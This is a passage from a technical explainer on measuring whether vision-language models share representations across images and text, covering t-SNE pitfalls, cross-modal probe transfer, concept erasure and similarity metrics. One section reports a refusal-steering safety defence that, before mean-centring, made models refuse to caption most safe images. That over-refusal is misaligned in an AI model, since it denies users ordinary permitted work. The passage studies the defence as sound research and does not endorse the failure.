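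**Case B: separate codes that look mixed.** Now let the concept lie along u in images and along a perpendicular direction v in text:

image = cu + n and text = cv + n,

where n is random noise, drawn afresh for each item, with a variance of 1 in each of 100 other dimensions. The noise contributes about 200 to the squared distance between any two items, so typical distances are about 14. The concept contributes 0 for two images of the same thing, 4 for two images of opposite things, and 2 for any image and any text. With the concepts balanced, the average squared distance is about 202 both within and across modalities. The noise contribution itself varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 28, which swamps differences of 2 or 4.

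A t-SNE or UMAP plot should therefore show a single cloud with the colours mixed. A PCA plot should too, because the variance along u and v is only 0.5 each, less than along any noise direction. The modalities have the same mean, and no flat boundary separates them. But a probe trained on the images relies on u, and u·h is 0 for every text, so the probe performs at chance on text.

Separate or mixed image and text clusters therefore don't show whether a model reuses any features across the two. The plots in Cases A and B both show distances correctly, but distance depends on the whole activation, and the concept may contribute very little to it.

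### When clusters on a map correspond to clusters in the data

Distances on the map are sometimes unreliable too. The best theoretical results for t-SNE are for data with well-separated clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger assume that any two points in the same cluster have an affinity pᵢⱼ of at least 1/(10 × n × cluster size), that the step size and exaggeration factor are within a certain range, and that all points start very close to the centre. Under these conditions, each cluster's diameter on the map shrinks exponentially during early exaggeration, down to a limit that depends mainly on its points' affinity to other clusters. If that affinity is close to zero, the cluster shrinks to a tiny ball. Two of these balls could overlap, but this is extremely unlikely if the starting positions are random.

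Case A meets the condition on affinities, with the images as one cluster and the texts as the other. The islands in its t-SNE plot are real clusters that also share a content direction.

Other data often fail the condition. *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) found that 23% of within-cluster pairs violated it in one standard benchmark and 48% in another, a set of handwritten digits. None of the seven datasets tested in the paper met the requirements of a later guarantee, which applies to roughly spherical clusters with wide gaps between them.

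Yang and colleagues also presented five datasets, of 58,000 to 11 million points, in which t-SNE failed to show clusters. Sorting each similarity matrix by cluster showed clear blocks, but the t-SNE maps looked like a diamond full of small fragments, a ball or a tangle. On the three smallest datasets, perplexities from 10 to 150 didn't help. Better optimisers often reached a lower loss without a clearer picture, while a different method displayed the clusters well in layouts that had a higher t-SNE loss. The problem in these cases is therefore the loss that t-SNE minimises. Image and text activations could likewise form distinct clusters and still look mixed on a t-SNE map. These datasets are very large, though, compared with a plot of a few hundred or a few thousand activations, where a perplexity of 30 covers a larger share of the points.

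The opposite error is more relevant to claims about a modality gap. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses the silhouette score to measure how well clusters are separated. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. An average score near 1 means the clusters are tight and far apart, and an average near 0 means they are barely separated.

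Their main theorem applies to any set of n points divided into clusters of at least two points each. For any ε between 0 and 1, there is another set of n points, in n − 1 dimensions, with a silhouette score ε times the original and exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. A possible map is any layout at which the gradient is zero. A map with two perfectly separated islands can therefore come from data with any silhouette score between 0 and 1.

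The proof uses the fact that adding a constant C to every squared distance leaves the affinities p(j|i) unchanged, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(−C/2σᵢ²). Geometrically, this moves each point a distance √(C/2) along a new dimension of its own. If points are 1 apart within clusters and 10 apart between them, the silhouette score is 0.9. With C = 10,000, the distances become 100.005 and 100.499 and the score drops to about 0.005, but the t-SNE map stays the same.

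Bergam and colleagues built such an impostor dataset for a real set of 2,638 blood cells, and its map was hard to distinguish from the original's. The impostor keeps the distances in the same order, so each point keeps its nearest neighbours. This is also why their theorem, which defines clusters by distances, is compatible with Linderman and Steinerberger's guarantee, which defines them by affinities. For a VLM, two separate clusters on the map are fairly good evidence that an image activation's closest neighbours are other images, but not that the gap between images and text is large compared with the spread of the activations.

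Small changes to the data can also produce a completely different t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any two maps t-SNE can produce for n points, and any tolerance above zero, there are two datasets, one producing each map, whose corresponding squared distances agree to within that tolerance. Both datasets are close to a regular simplex, in which all points are equally far apart. A regular simplex of n points needs n − 1 dimensions, so 5,120-dimensional activations have more than enough for a map of a few hundred tokens. Real activations may or may not be nearly equidistant, and a histogram of their pairwise distances would settle this.

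Adding even one point to a dataset can change its t-SNE map. Another theorem describes two datasets, one with a silhouette score of 0 however its points are grouped and the other with a score of 0.42. Adding a certain point to both gives them the same set of possible maps. The theorem holds at a perplexity of 1, which nobody would normally use, but experiments show a similar effect at ordinary settings. Bergam and colleagues mapped two clusters totalling 400 points in 2,000 dimensions, which appeared as two islands. When they added a point at the overall mean, it became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and the islands disappeared. With 2,225 news articles, adding about 220 points halved the silhouette score of the map.

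t-SNE also hides outliers. Measure how far a point stands out by the width of the empty band between it and all the others, divided by the diameter of the rest (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). For large n, no possible map has a value above about 3.27, whatever the input, and the maps in the experiments seldom exceeded 0.2. A few image tokens with extreme activations could therefore look quite ordinary.

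UMAP had similar problems in the same study, though the evidence is experimental. It produced nearly the same clusters for the blood cells and their impostor, but in different positions, and it was very unstable on nearly equidistant points. Adding a single point disrupted the plot less than in t-SNE, but adding several could change the shapes of the clusters considerably.

### Common misreadings

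Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, applied t-SNE to simple data whose structure they knew. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, t-SNE plotted both at about the same size because it adapts to local density. They also tested three clusters, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 reproduced these distances when each cluster had 50 points, but no perplexity they tried reproduced them with 200 points per cluster. At a perplexity of 2, 500 points of pure noise in 100 dimensions formed pronounced clumps.

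One of their examples has two groups of 75 points around the same centre in 50 dimensions, one of them 50 times as tight as the other. At a perplexity of 50, the map showed the tight group surrounded by a ring. Similarly, if image activations are much longer or more varied than text activations, a map can show the two modalities apart even when there is no offset between their means.

People often read more into these plots than they can show. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business and found that misinterpretation was common. The most frequent task was comparing clusters, which 46 of the papers did. Cashman and colleagues consider this task error-prone because it invites readers to interpret long distances. In 34 papers, regions or axes of the plot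 were given a meaning, which can be legitimate for PCA, the method many of these papers used, but not for t-SNE. The review excluded computer science, so it provides no error rate for work on VLMs.

### Two published maps

In *SEAM*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) built a test that presents the same problem either as text or as an image. For instance, a chess position appears as a picture of the board or as a line of standard chess notation. The other problems use chemical structures, sheet music and graphs, and the test has 3,200 questions in total. They then made t-SNE maps of the final layer of two adapter VLMs, the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. For comparison, they did the same with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

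On CIFAR-100, activations from text, images and the two combined overlapped. On the new test, they formed three mostly separate clusters. Tang and colleagues conclude that current VLMs struggle to form unified representations when the same information comes in different notations. They consider whether the final layer simply encodes the input format, but argue that both datasets would then show a similar pattern.

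A small change to Case A shows why that reply doesn't work. Suppose the offset between images and text stays at 10, but c is ±20 instead of ±1. Opposite concepts now lie 40 apart within a modality, while the same concept still lies 10 apart across modalities, so the map shows a dog island and a car island, each with both colours. Only the distance between concepts has changed. Photographs from 100 classes probably differ more from one another than chess positions do. One fixed difference between formats could therefore produce mixing on CIFAR-100 and separate islands for each format on the chess problems, even if the model used the same content directions throughout.

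One prompt also consists largely of image tokens and the other of strings such as chess notation, so any average over tokens would differ between them. The smaller model answered only 30% of the problems correctly from text and 35% from images, where guessing among four options gives 25%, so it may have had little relevant content to represent in a shared way. The maps suggest that an activation's neighbours in the final layer tend to come from the same input format, but they don't support a conclusion about shared features.

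The model's answers are better evidence that the format matters. The larger model answered 55% of the questions correctly from text and 48% from images, and chose the same option in both formats 45% of the time. If its choices in the two formats were independent, with wrong answers spread evenly over the options, they would agree about 34% of the time. The model is therefore more consistent than chance, though this may only be because some questions are easy in both formats. These results are evidence about the accuracy gap and don't show where the model's features lie.

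A map in *Mixture of Probes* (Reilly, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a different problem. The model's design largely determines the result. Its "probes" are trained tokens that collect information from the layers of a vision encoder and pass it to a language model, not linear classifiers. The inputs are video from a wearable camera, video from a fixed camera, and depth maps, so the map doesn't compare images with text. Each input type has eight probes of its own, and all three share eight general ones.

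In the t-SNE map, the type-specific probes formed a separate cluster for each input type. The general probes formed their own cluster, which contained smaller clusters for the different types. Reilly and colleagues interpret this to mean that the type-specific probes specialise, while the general probes share a representation space that keeps enough context to help transfer between input types.

But each set of type-specific probes starts from its own random values and has its own attention weights, so the sets would probably separate even if all three inputs had identical content. The general probes start from the same values and use the same weights for every input, which makes a single cluster more likely. A term in the training loss also pushes the general probes away from the specific ones for the same input. The map confirms these design choices had roughly the intended effect, but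 it can't show whether the general probes carry content that transfers.

The same paper contains better evidence for both claims. Reilly and colleagues subtracted each group's mean, found the ten directions in the full space along which the group varied most, and measured how far apart the resulting subspaces were. The distances were consistently larger with the extra loss term than without it. Because the means were subtracted, an offset can't produce this difference. Adding general probes to the specific ones also raised accuracy by 1.5 points on video from the worn camera, 0.2 on fixed-camera video and 1.4 on depth. These gains are modest, but they measure how much the general probes help the model, while the map shows only where the probes lie.

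### How to make a map informative

Maps can still be useful. Someone looking at a set of activations for the first time doesn't know which numbers to compute, and a map can reveal duplicates, mislabelled items or an unexpected third group within seconds. The invariance that exaggerates clusters can also help. When Bergam and colleagues placed two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more uniform as the number of dimensions rose, but t-SNE kept finding both clusters. Cashman and colleagues describe single-cell genetics papers that use a map to suggest hypotheses for later tests, while papers in other fields draw conclusions directly from the plot.

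Images and text have to go into a single t-SNE fit, because t-SNE can rotate or rearrange separate maps arbitrarily, so positions on one can't be compared with positions on the other. The fit also has to be repeated at several perplexities and from several random starts, because both can change the map. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on points along a knotted loop. At a perplexity of 2, three of the five maps broke the loop in different places, while at 50 all five looked the same.

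A second map, made from mean-centred activations for matching content, helps to distinguish an offset between the modalities from a difference in how they represent concepts. Colouring the points by both concept and modality shows what each island contains. The table gives the expected maps for Case A, Case B, and a variant of Case A in which text uses v instead of u and the concepts are strong enough to stand out.

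| How the model represents the concept | Map of the original activations | Map after centring |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, large offset (Case A) | One island per modality | One island per concept, with both modalities in it |
| Different directions, large offset | One island per modality | Four islands, one for each concept in each modality |
| Different directions, hidden in noise (Case B) | One mixed cloud | One mixed cloud |

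The original maps in the first two rows look alike, but the code is shared only in the first row. If a paper shows only such a map, readers cannot tell which case it represents.

Finally, researchers should report a score computed in the full space alongside the map. The silhouette score is convenient because it can be computed on the same activations with either modalities or concepts as the clusters. In Case A, it is 0.90 by modality and 0.16 by concept before centring, and about −0.03 by modality and exactly 1 by concept afterwards. A centred map of real activations is wrong if it mixes the colours while the score by modality stays high.

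In Case B, though, both scores are close to zero before and after centring, and colouring the map by concept reveals nothing. The concept is perfectly readable within each modality, but it contributes too little to the distances for any distance-based method to detect it. Researchers need a method trained on the dog and car labels, such as a linear probe.

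## Linear probes trained on one modality and tested on the other

Researchers can train a linear probe to tell dogs from cars in text and then test it on images, or the reverse. If the same direction separates dogs from cars in both modalities, the probe should still work on the modality it wasn't trained on.

### The transfer test

The test needs activations from the same layer for the same concepts in both forms, for example photographs of dogs and cars and sentences about dogs and cars. A probe trained on the sentences predicts "dog" when w·h + b is above zero. Researchers measure its accuracy on new sentences and on photographs, then do the same with a probe trained on photographs. That fills four cells:

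| | Tested on text | Tested on images |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on text** | How readable the concept is in text | Transfer from text to images |
| **Trained on images** | Transfer from images to text | How readable the concept is in images |

A probe's accuracy on the other modality means little without the accuracy of a probe trained and tested on that modality. If a probe trained on images reaches only 60% on new images, then a text-trained probe that reaches 58% on the same images has transferred almost perfectly.

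Each probe has to learn from one modality alone, because a probe trained on both can simply add up two separate dog directions.

Transfer can also work better one way than the other. Suppose text represents "dog" along a direction u, while images represent it along both u and an image-only direction p, with the p component three times as large. If the noise is equal in all directions, a probe trained on images learns w = (u + 3p)/√10. Mentioning a dog in a sentence shifts this probe's score only about a third as much as it would shift the score of a probe along u, so the image-trained probe misclassifies many sentences because of noise. A probe trained on text learns u, which also works well on images.

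In an adapter VLM, the result also depends on whether the activations come from the image tokens or from the last token of the prompt, which is a text token even when the prompt contains an image. Successful transfer at the last token means that image content has reached a text position in a form that matches text, but the image tokens may still represent that content differently. The prompt should ask the same question in both conditions without naming the concept, because otherwise the probe can detect the answer from the question.

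### Threshold failures and direction failures

An offset t between the modalities shifts every image's score by w·t, so a text-trained probe can fail on images even when w separates the image classes. Take the offset from Case A, with images at +5 along m, texts at −5, and the concept c = ±1 along u in both. A probe with w = u + 0.3m and b = 1.5 gives every text the score c, because 0.3 × (−5) + 1.5 = 0. It classifies the texts perfectly, and training can't rule it out because these texts never vary along m. On images, its score is c + 3, which is 4 for dogs and 2 for cars. The probe therefore labels every image "dog" and gets 50% on a balanced test, although every dog scores higher than every car.

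Centring each modality on its own mean before training and testing removes the shift. Alternatively, researchers can report the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen dog scores higher than a randomly chosen car, with ties counting half. Adding a constant to all scores doesn't change it. These are the results for a text-trained probe on images in three idealised situations:

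| Situation | Accuracy | AUC | Accuracy after centring | Accuracy of an image-trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, wrong threshold | 50% | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Perpendicular directions | 50% | 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| Concept absent from the image activations | 50% | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

Accuracy alone can't distinguish the three. An AUC far below 0.5 means the probe's direction encodes the concept in both modalities but with opposite signs.

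Unlike centring, the AUC doesn't require dogs to make up the same share of the images as of the texts. With more than two classes, each class k has its own weights, so the offset adds a different amount, wₖ·t, to each class's score, and the probe can assign every image to the same class. Centring, or computing an AUC for each class against the rest, avoids this problem.

*Cosine Misleads* (2026) standardises activations by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a probe's accuracy doesn't merely reflect the size of the activations. In a transfer test, applying the training modality's means and deviations to both modalities preserves the offset between them. Using each modality's own values removes the offset but also rescales each coordinate separately. This amounts to a simple learned map, so successful transfer may only mean that the code is alignable.

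Threshold errors can be extreme. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) trained probes to classify whether an image and its caption matched. On a test set of only mismatched pairs, accuracy started at 0% in the earliest layers, probably because the probes were biased towards classifying pairs as matched. Computing an AUC would require matched pairs in the test set too.

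### Reading harmful images with a direction from text

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) come close to running the transfer test inside adapter VLMs in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*. They collected last-token activations from harmful text prompts that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. They then subtracted the mean activation for the harmless prompts from the mean for the harmful ones to get a *refusal direction*. The projection of an activation onto this direction works like a probe score, although the direction isn't a trained probe. They computed this projection for safe and unsafe images.

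Without centring, both safe and unsafe images projected strongly onto the refusal direction in Gemma 3. D'Incà and colleagues estimated the offset from images of random plain colours, which have no safety-relevant content, and subtracted the mean activation of those images. Unsafe images then lay towards refused text and safe images towards accepted text.

They also built a defence that pushes an activation further towards refusal if its projection is above a threshold of zero. Without centring, the defence made the model Molmo2 refuse to caption 99.2% of safe images and 97.1% of unsafe ones. With centring, Molmo2 refused 7.3% of safe images and 68.1% of unsafe ones. In InternVL3.5, centring cut refusals of safe images from 63.9% to 10.3%, while refusals of unsafe images barely changed, from 72.8% to 70.4%. A threshold failure should produce this pattern, but centring also changes how hard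 the defence pushes, so the threshold may not explain the whole improvement.

Their other measure of success is less convincing. It is the average cosine between unsafe images and the refusal direction, minus the same average for safe images, and it rose after centring. But subtracting the same vector from every image doesn't change the difference between the two groups' average projections. The gap in cosines grew because the centred vectors are shorter. An AUC for the raw projections would have shown how well the text direction ranked the images, and centring could not have changed it.

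Harmful text and harmful images may still differ in how many directions their representations span. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, found that about five directions captured the refusal signal for text, while the signal for images spanned at least 50 in the models where they could measure it. The two results are compatible if a text direction picks up one part of a broader image signal. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports that requests whose harmful part is in an image lie closer to harmless requests than harmful text requests do, but it relies on a t-SNE map, where such distances are unreliable.

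### Photographs, written words and synthesised images

For dual encoders, there is evidence that classifiers transfer between modalities at the output. Earlier work found that text could replace images as input to a classifier in CLIP's output space. *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (2025) uses this finding to train a classifier first on image vectors and then on text vectors.

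*Reading Between the Layers* (2026) tested whether classification transferred between photographs and pictures of written class names across the layers of vision encoders. It used up to 1,000 classes and varied the fonts, sizes and backgrounds of the words. In CLIP, photographs became classifiable first, then written words, and transfer between them appeared only in the deepest layers. In DINO and MAE, two encoders trained without captions, transfer stayed near the baseline. Training with language therefore seems to matter, although the encoders differ in other ways too. Because the words were shown as pictures, the study compares two visual forms of a concept and does not test whether image tokens match text tokens inside a language model.

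*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) compares text and image representations inside a language model, using a kind of reversed transfer test. For a concept such as Jupiter, the researchers extracted a vector from the text "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3 4B. They then adjusted the pixels of an image for 600 steps until its representation at that layer aligned with the vector, and asked another model what the image showed. They did this at seven of Gemma's 34 layers, from layer 1 to layer 30.

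If the optimised image is recognisably Jupiter, that is good evidence that the text vector also points towards Jupiter among image representations, because the procedure uses no pictures of the planet. An unrecognisable image is only weak evidence against alignment, since the optimisation may have found meaningless pixels that fit the vector. The researchers therefore treat their results as a lower bound on alignment. However, only animals were reliably recognisable without a hint about the category, and the main results use such hints. A hint like "planet" would leave few candidates, so the recognition rate has to be compared with the rate for guessing from the hint alone.

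### Controls

A probe may succeed because it has memorised its training examples. To control for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label and kept that label wherever the word occurred, so a powerful enough probe could memorise the labels and apply them to new sentences. Much higher accuracy on the real task than on this *control task* suggests that the probe's success comes from information in the representation rather than memorisation.

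In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) probed several VLMs stage by stage and used a weaker version of this control, in which they shuffled the labels. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (2025), which presents a toolkit for probing VLMs, also shuffles the labels. If the labels are shuffled across individual examples, nothing the probe learns can help on new examples, so its accuracy falls to about chance however much it can memorise. For LLaVA-NeXT's vision encoder, Chandhok and colleagues got 10.4% on everyday objects and 4.7% on dog breeds, with 15 classes in each, which roughly fits this. But they also got 9% at the decoder on a counting task with four options, where random labels should give about 25%, so something else may have gone wrong.

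As a control for a transfer test, researchers can sort the concepts into two arbitrary groups, such as dogs, boats and chairs against cars, cats and lamps, and use the same groups in both modalities. A linear probe can usually learn this grouping too. If it transfers as well as an "animal or vehicle" probe, the transfer comes from matching individual concepts across modalities, and the "animal or vehicle" probe hasn't necessarily found a direction for animals.

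Testing on held-out concepts addresses the same problem more directly. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* divided its class labels into three sets, trained the image–caption probe on two and tested it on the third. In the middle layers, the probe was as accurate on the new labels as on the old ones, so it had learned something general about whether an image and a caption match.

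Testing an untrained model shows how much a probe can learn from the form of the input. A probe trained on one modality in such a model should perform at chance on the other, and higher accuracy suggests a flaw in the data.

Researchers should also test probes on sentence templates left out of training, because a probe trained on "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a car" may rely on details of that sentence pattern. Probes can similarly rely on the backgrounds of photographs. When Chandhok and colleagues blacked out objects but left the backgrounds, a probe on LLaVA-NeXT's vision encoder still identified 63.7% of the objects. With only silhouettes on a white background, accuracy was 47.9%. An image-trained probe that partly relies on grass and roads will do worse on sentences that mention neither, even if the model represents dogs along the same direction in both modalities.

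### Probes within a single modality

Most published probes fill only the cells of the table in which training and test modality are the same. The ImageNet probes of Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, for example, read image classes from LLaVA-NeXT's residual stream. Chandhok and colleagues also stayed with images, but compared three places in each model: the vision encoder, the connector and the output of the language model, or decoder. They averaged the token vectors at each place, trained a linear probe on the averages, and compared its accuracy with the model's written answers. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, in per cent:

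| Task | Encoder probe | Connector probe | Decoder probe | Written answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 | about 7 |
| Dog breeds | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 | about 7 |
| Bird species | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 | about 7 |
| Counting | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 25 |
| Spatial relations | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 25 |

Linear probes can easily identify dog breeds after the connector but not after the decoder. Averaging over tokens could hide a breed that only a few tokens represent, but the model's written answers are just as poor, so the decoder seems to make little use of the information. Chandhok and colleagues attribute this to the joint training of connector and decoder, and found that only 0.17% of LLaVA's 665,000 fine-tuning samples concerned dog breeds. A larger decoder helped somewhat, with the decoder probe reaching 51.3%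 on breeds in the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, against 37.5% in the 7-billion-parameter version.

Spatial relations show the opposite pattern. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder fails to capture how objects are arranged, which is doubtful because the decoder gets all its information about the image through the encoder and connector. The information that raised accuracy from 51% to 61% was therefore already in the image tokens. Averaging over patches blurs where each object is, which may be why the first two probes did not detect this information.

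The high accuracy after the connector isn't evidence that images and text share a code either. If the connector only rotated the encoder's vectors, a linear probe trained on the rotated vectors would decode every concept as accurately as before, whether or not the concept's new direction matched its direction in text.

In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) asked whether learning to process images makes a language model's representations of text more visual. They compared the decoders of two VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, with the text-only models those decoders came from. The inputs were short programs that draw up to eight rectangles and trapeziums, with the lines in random order. To tell how many of each shape a program draws, a model has to work out which lines belong together and at what angles they meet.

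One set of linear probes predicted the number of rectangles or trapeziums from the average activation over the program's tokens. The second set was a pair of learned linear maps, one applied to the program's activations and the other to the vector that DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without text, produces for the finished drawing. These maps were used to pick the right drawing out of 256. On both tests, the vision-trained decoders did about as well as the text-only ones, and both clearly beat decoders with random weights. The second test gave the same result with another vision encoder and with ordinary photographs and captions. The VLMs were also no better than the text-only models at counting shapes from the program, though they did far better when given the drawing.

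This doesn't show that the VLMs have separate codes for images and text. The probes read no image tokens, and the second test learns a map for each side, so at best it shows that the two sides can be aligned. A model could use the same direction for "rectangle" in both modalities and still fail to recognize a rectangle from a list of coordinates.

A further experiment supports that reading. Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to match, when given only the program, its own last-token activations for the drawing. The training used no counting questions or answers and at most four shapes per drawing, but the model got better at counting shapes from programs, even those with up to eight shapes. Its probe accuracy also rose, so the probes can detect visual structure when a model has it, though practice on the same kind of data may account for some of the rise.

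### Principal angles

A probe can transfer well even when the two modalities use different directions. Suppose the averages for dog and car images lie ten standard deviations apart, along a direction at 70 degrees to the text probe. The averages then differ by 10 × cos 70° ≈ 3.4 standard deviations along the probe, and with normally distributed noise the AUC is still 0.99. Researchers have to compare the directions themselves to find out how close they are.

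For many concepts at once, researchers can train a set of probes on each modality and compare the subspaces the two sets span. Let the columns of Q₁ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the image probes' subspace, and let Q₂ be the same for text. The singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the *principal angles* between the subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, the second is the smallest among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. An angle of 0 degrees means the subspaces share a direction, and if all the angles are 90 degrees, the subspaces are perpendicular.

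The number of probes affects the angles. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, the smallest angle between two random 10-dimensional subspaces is roughly 85 degrees, but between two random 1,000-dimensional subspaces it is only about 38 degrees. A small angle between the probes for 1,000 ImageNet classes could therefore arise by chance, and researchers should compare it with the angles for probes trained on random labels.

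Image and text probes can also differ when the concept moves activations in the same direction in both modalities. Suppose "dog" adds (1, 0) to an activation in both. If the noise in text is equal and independent in both coordinates, the best text probe is (1, 0). If the noise in images has a correlation of 0.9 between the coordinates, the best image probe is proportional to (1, −0.9), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels much of the noise in the first. The two probes are 42 degrees apart. The difference between class averages is still (1, 0) in both modalities, so comparing those differences avoids the problem.

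Principal angles also don't show which direction encodes which concept. If the axes for "dog" and "car" in images are swapped in text, every angle is 0, but a "dog" probe trained on one modality doesn't transfer to the other.

### Erasing a concept from one modality

Another approach removes the text directions for a concept and checks whether images still carry it. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) for such erasure in 2020. It trains a probe w, removes its direction from every activation,

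h′ = h − (w·h)w / ‖w‖²,

then trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats this until new probes perform at chance. Belrose and colleagues followed in 2023 with LEACE, which needs no repetition. For a concept with two classes, let δ be the difference between the class averages and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. LEACE computes

h′ = h − [w·(h − h̄)] δ, with w = Σ⁻¹δ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The method measures the concept with a probe w but subtracts it along δ, the direction in which the concept moves activations. Afterwards both classes have the same average activation, so no linear probe trained in the usual way can do better than a constant guess.

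To use this erasure as a transfer test, researchers fit w and δ on text, apply them to images with h̄ set to the image mean, and train a new image probe on the result. If the concept shifts image activations along a multiple of δ, the erasure makes the average activations of images with and without the concept equal, even when noise gives images a different best probe. In the two-coordinate example, it would remove "dog" from both modalities although their best probes are 42 degrees apart. If images instead represent the concept along a direction v perpendicular to δ, the difference between the two averages becomes v − (w·v)δ, which is never zero, so a new image probe can still detect the concept.

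An image probe may still work after directions are removed even if the modalities share some of them, because images may represent "dog" both along δ and along directions of their own. The drop in accuracy therefore matters as much as the accuracy that remains. INLP also tends to remove many directions, which can damage an image code unrelated to text. Removing the same number of random directions gives a baseline for that damage.

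### Unused directions, missing concepts and nonlinear codes

A probe can find a direction that the model never uses. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites work by Roy and colleagues in which directions found by probes had no causal effect on a model's behaviour in tests of hallucination, refusal and multimodal perception. If a probe transfers well between images and text, that would mean both modalities contain the concept in the same form, but later layers might not use the direction the probe found.

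Poor transfer can have causes other than separate codes. For example, an image-trained rectangle probe would probably do badly on the text of Singh and colleagues' programs, because the models don't reliably work out the shapes from coordinates. Such a case is visible in the table because a text-trained probe does badly on text too.

A nonlinear code can produce the same pattern. Suppose two coordinates have the same sign for images of dogs and opposite signs for images of cars. Every linear score then has an AUC of 0.5, but a small neural network, such as the two-layer probe with 512 hidden units in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, can separate the two classes. If such a probe succeeds on images where a linear one fails, the model represents the concept, but not as a direction.

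A probe's direction can affect a model's answers on a task even when the probe transfers poorly to that task. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a probe trained to tell left from right in Qwen2-VL-2B was only 60% accurate at telling above from below. Yet strengthening its direction corrected a third of the model's mistakes about above and below, far more than random directions did. The researchers suggest that both axes share a component for "first" and "second". That transfer was between two spatial axes, but a probe that does little better than chance on the other modality could be missing a shared component in the same way.

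## Comparing neighbours and decoding image tokens into words

A linear probe can only test concepts that someone has labelled. Two kinds of test avoid this limit. One compares how photographs relate to each other with how their captions relate to each other. The other translates individual image tokens into words, using vectors that the language model already has for text.

### Three ways to compare arrangements

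A set of n photographs has vectors x₁, …, xₙ, and their captions have vectors y₁, …, yₙ. To compute the *mutual nearest-neighbour overlap*, we list the k photographs closest to photograph i and the k captions closest to caption i. The score for pair i is the fraction of the listed photographs whose own captions are also listed, and the overall score is the average over all pairs. Two unrelated lists would score about k/n.

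*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) uses the similarities between all items, not just the closest ones. With each modality's mean subtracted, let Kᵢⱼ = x̃ᵢ·x̃ⱼ for the photographs and Lᵢⱼ = ỹᵢ·ỹⱼ for the captions. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²), with each sum over all i and j.

CKA is 1 when the two tables of similarities are proportional, but its chance level can be far above 0. For n items represented by unrelated vectors of p and q independent random numbers, the chance level is roughly 1/√((1 + n/p)(1 + n/q)). With 1,000 items in 1,024 and 2,560 dimensions, it is about 0.6. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the chance level, but wider networks can still score higher without having more similar representations.

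Neither measure compares an image vector with a text vector. Rotating all the image vectors together leaves their distances and dot products unchanged, so both scores stay the same. The measures can therefore detect that image and text representations could be aligned, but can't show that they already share a subspace.

*Procrustes matching* finds the rotation or reflection matrix Q that minimises Σ‖Qx̃ᵢ − ỹᵢ‖². The solution is Q = UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of Σ ỹᵢx̃ᵢᵀ. The remaining error doesn't show whether the code is shared either, because Q absorbs any rotation. But if images and text occupy the same space, researchers can compare this error with the error without Q. If Q barely improves the match, the code is close to shared. They need to make this comparison on pairs that weren't used to fit Q, because with far fewer pairs than dimensions a rotation can bring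 even unrelated vectors close together.

To see how the measures differ, suppose text has one direction for animals versus vehicles and another for size, with dog = (2, −1), horse = (2, 1), bicycle = (−2, −1) and truck = (−2, 1). The table compares these text vectors with three possible image codes. "Linear prediction" is the correlation between the text vectors and the best linear prediction of them from the image vectors.

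| Image code | Neighbour overlap (k = 1) | CKA | Linear prediction | Average cosine of matching vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to text | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated by 90 degrees | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Same directions, size four times as strong | 0 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.8 |

The rotated code has perfect neighbour overlap, but a text probe for animals sorts its images by size instead, so the code isn't shared. With the stretched code, which is shared, the same probe works perfectly, but the overlap is zero because the dog photograph is now closest to the bicycle. Neighbour overlap alone therefore can't show whether a code is shared.

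### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks grow and train on more data, their representations converge on a common representation of the world, whatever the modality. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Their main evidence was the neighbour overlap between separately trained vision and language models. They compared the 10 nearest neighbours of each item in a set of 1,024 image–text pairs from Wikipedia, and found that stronger language models overlapped more with vision models.

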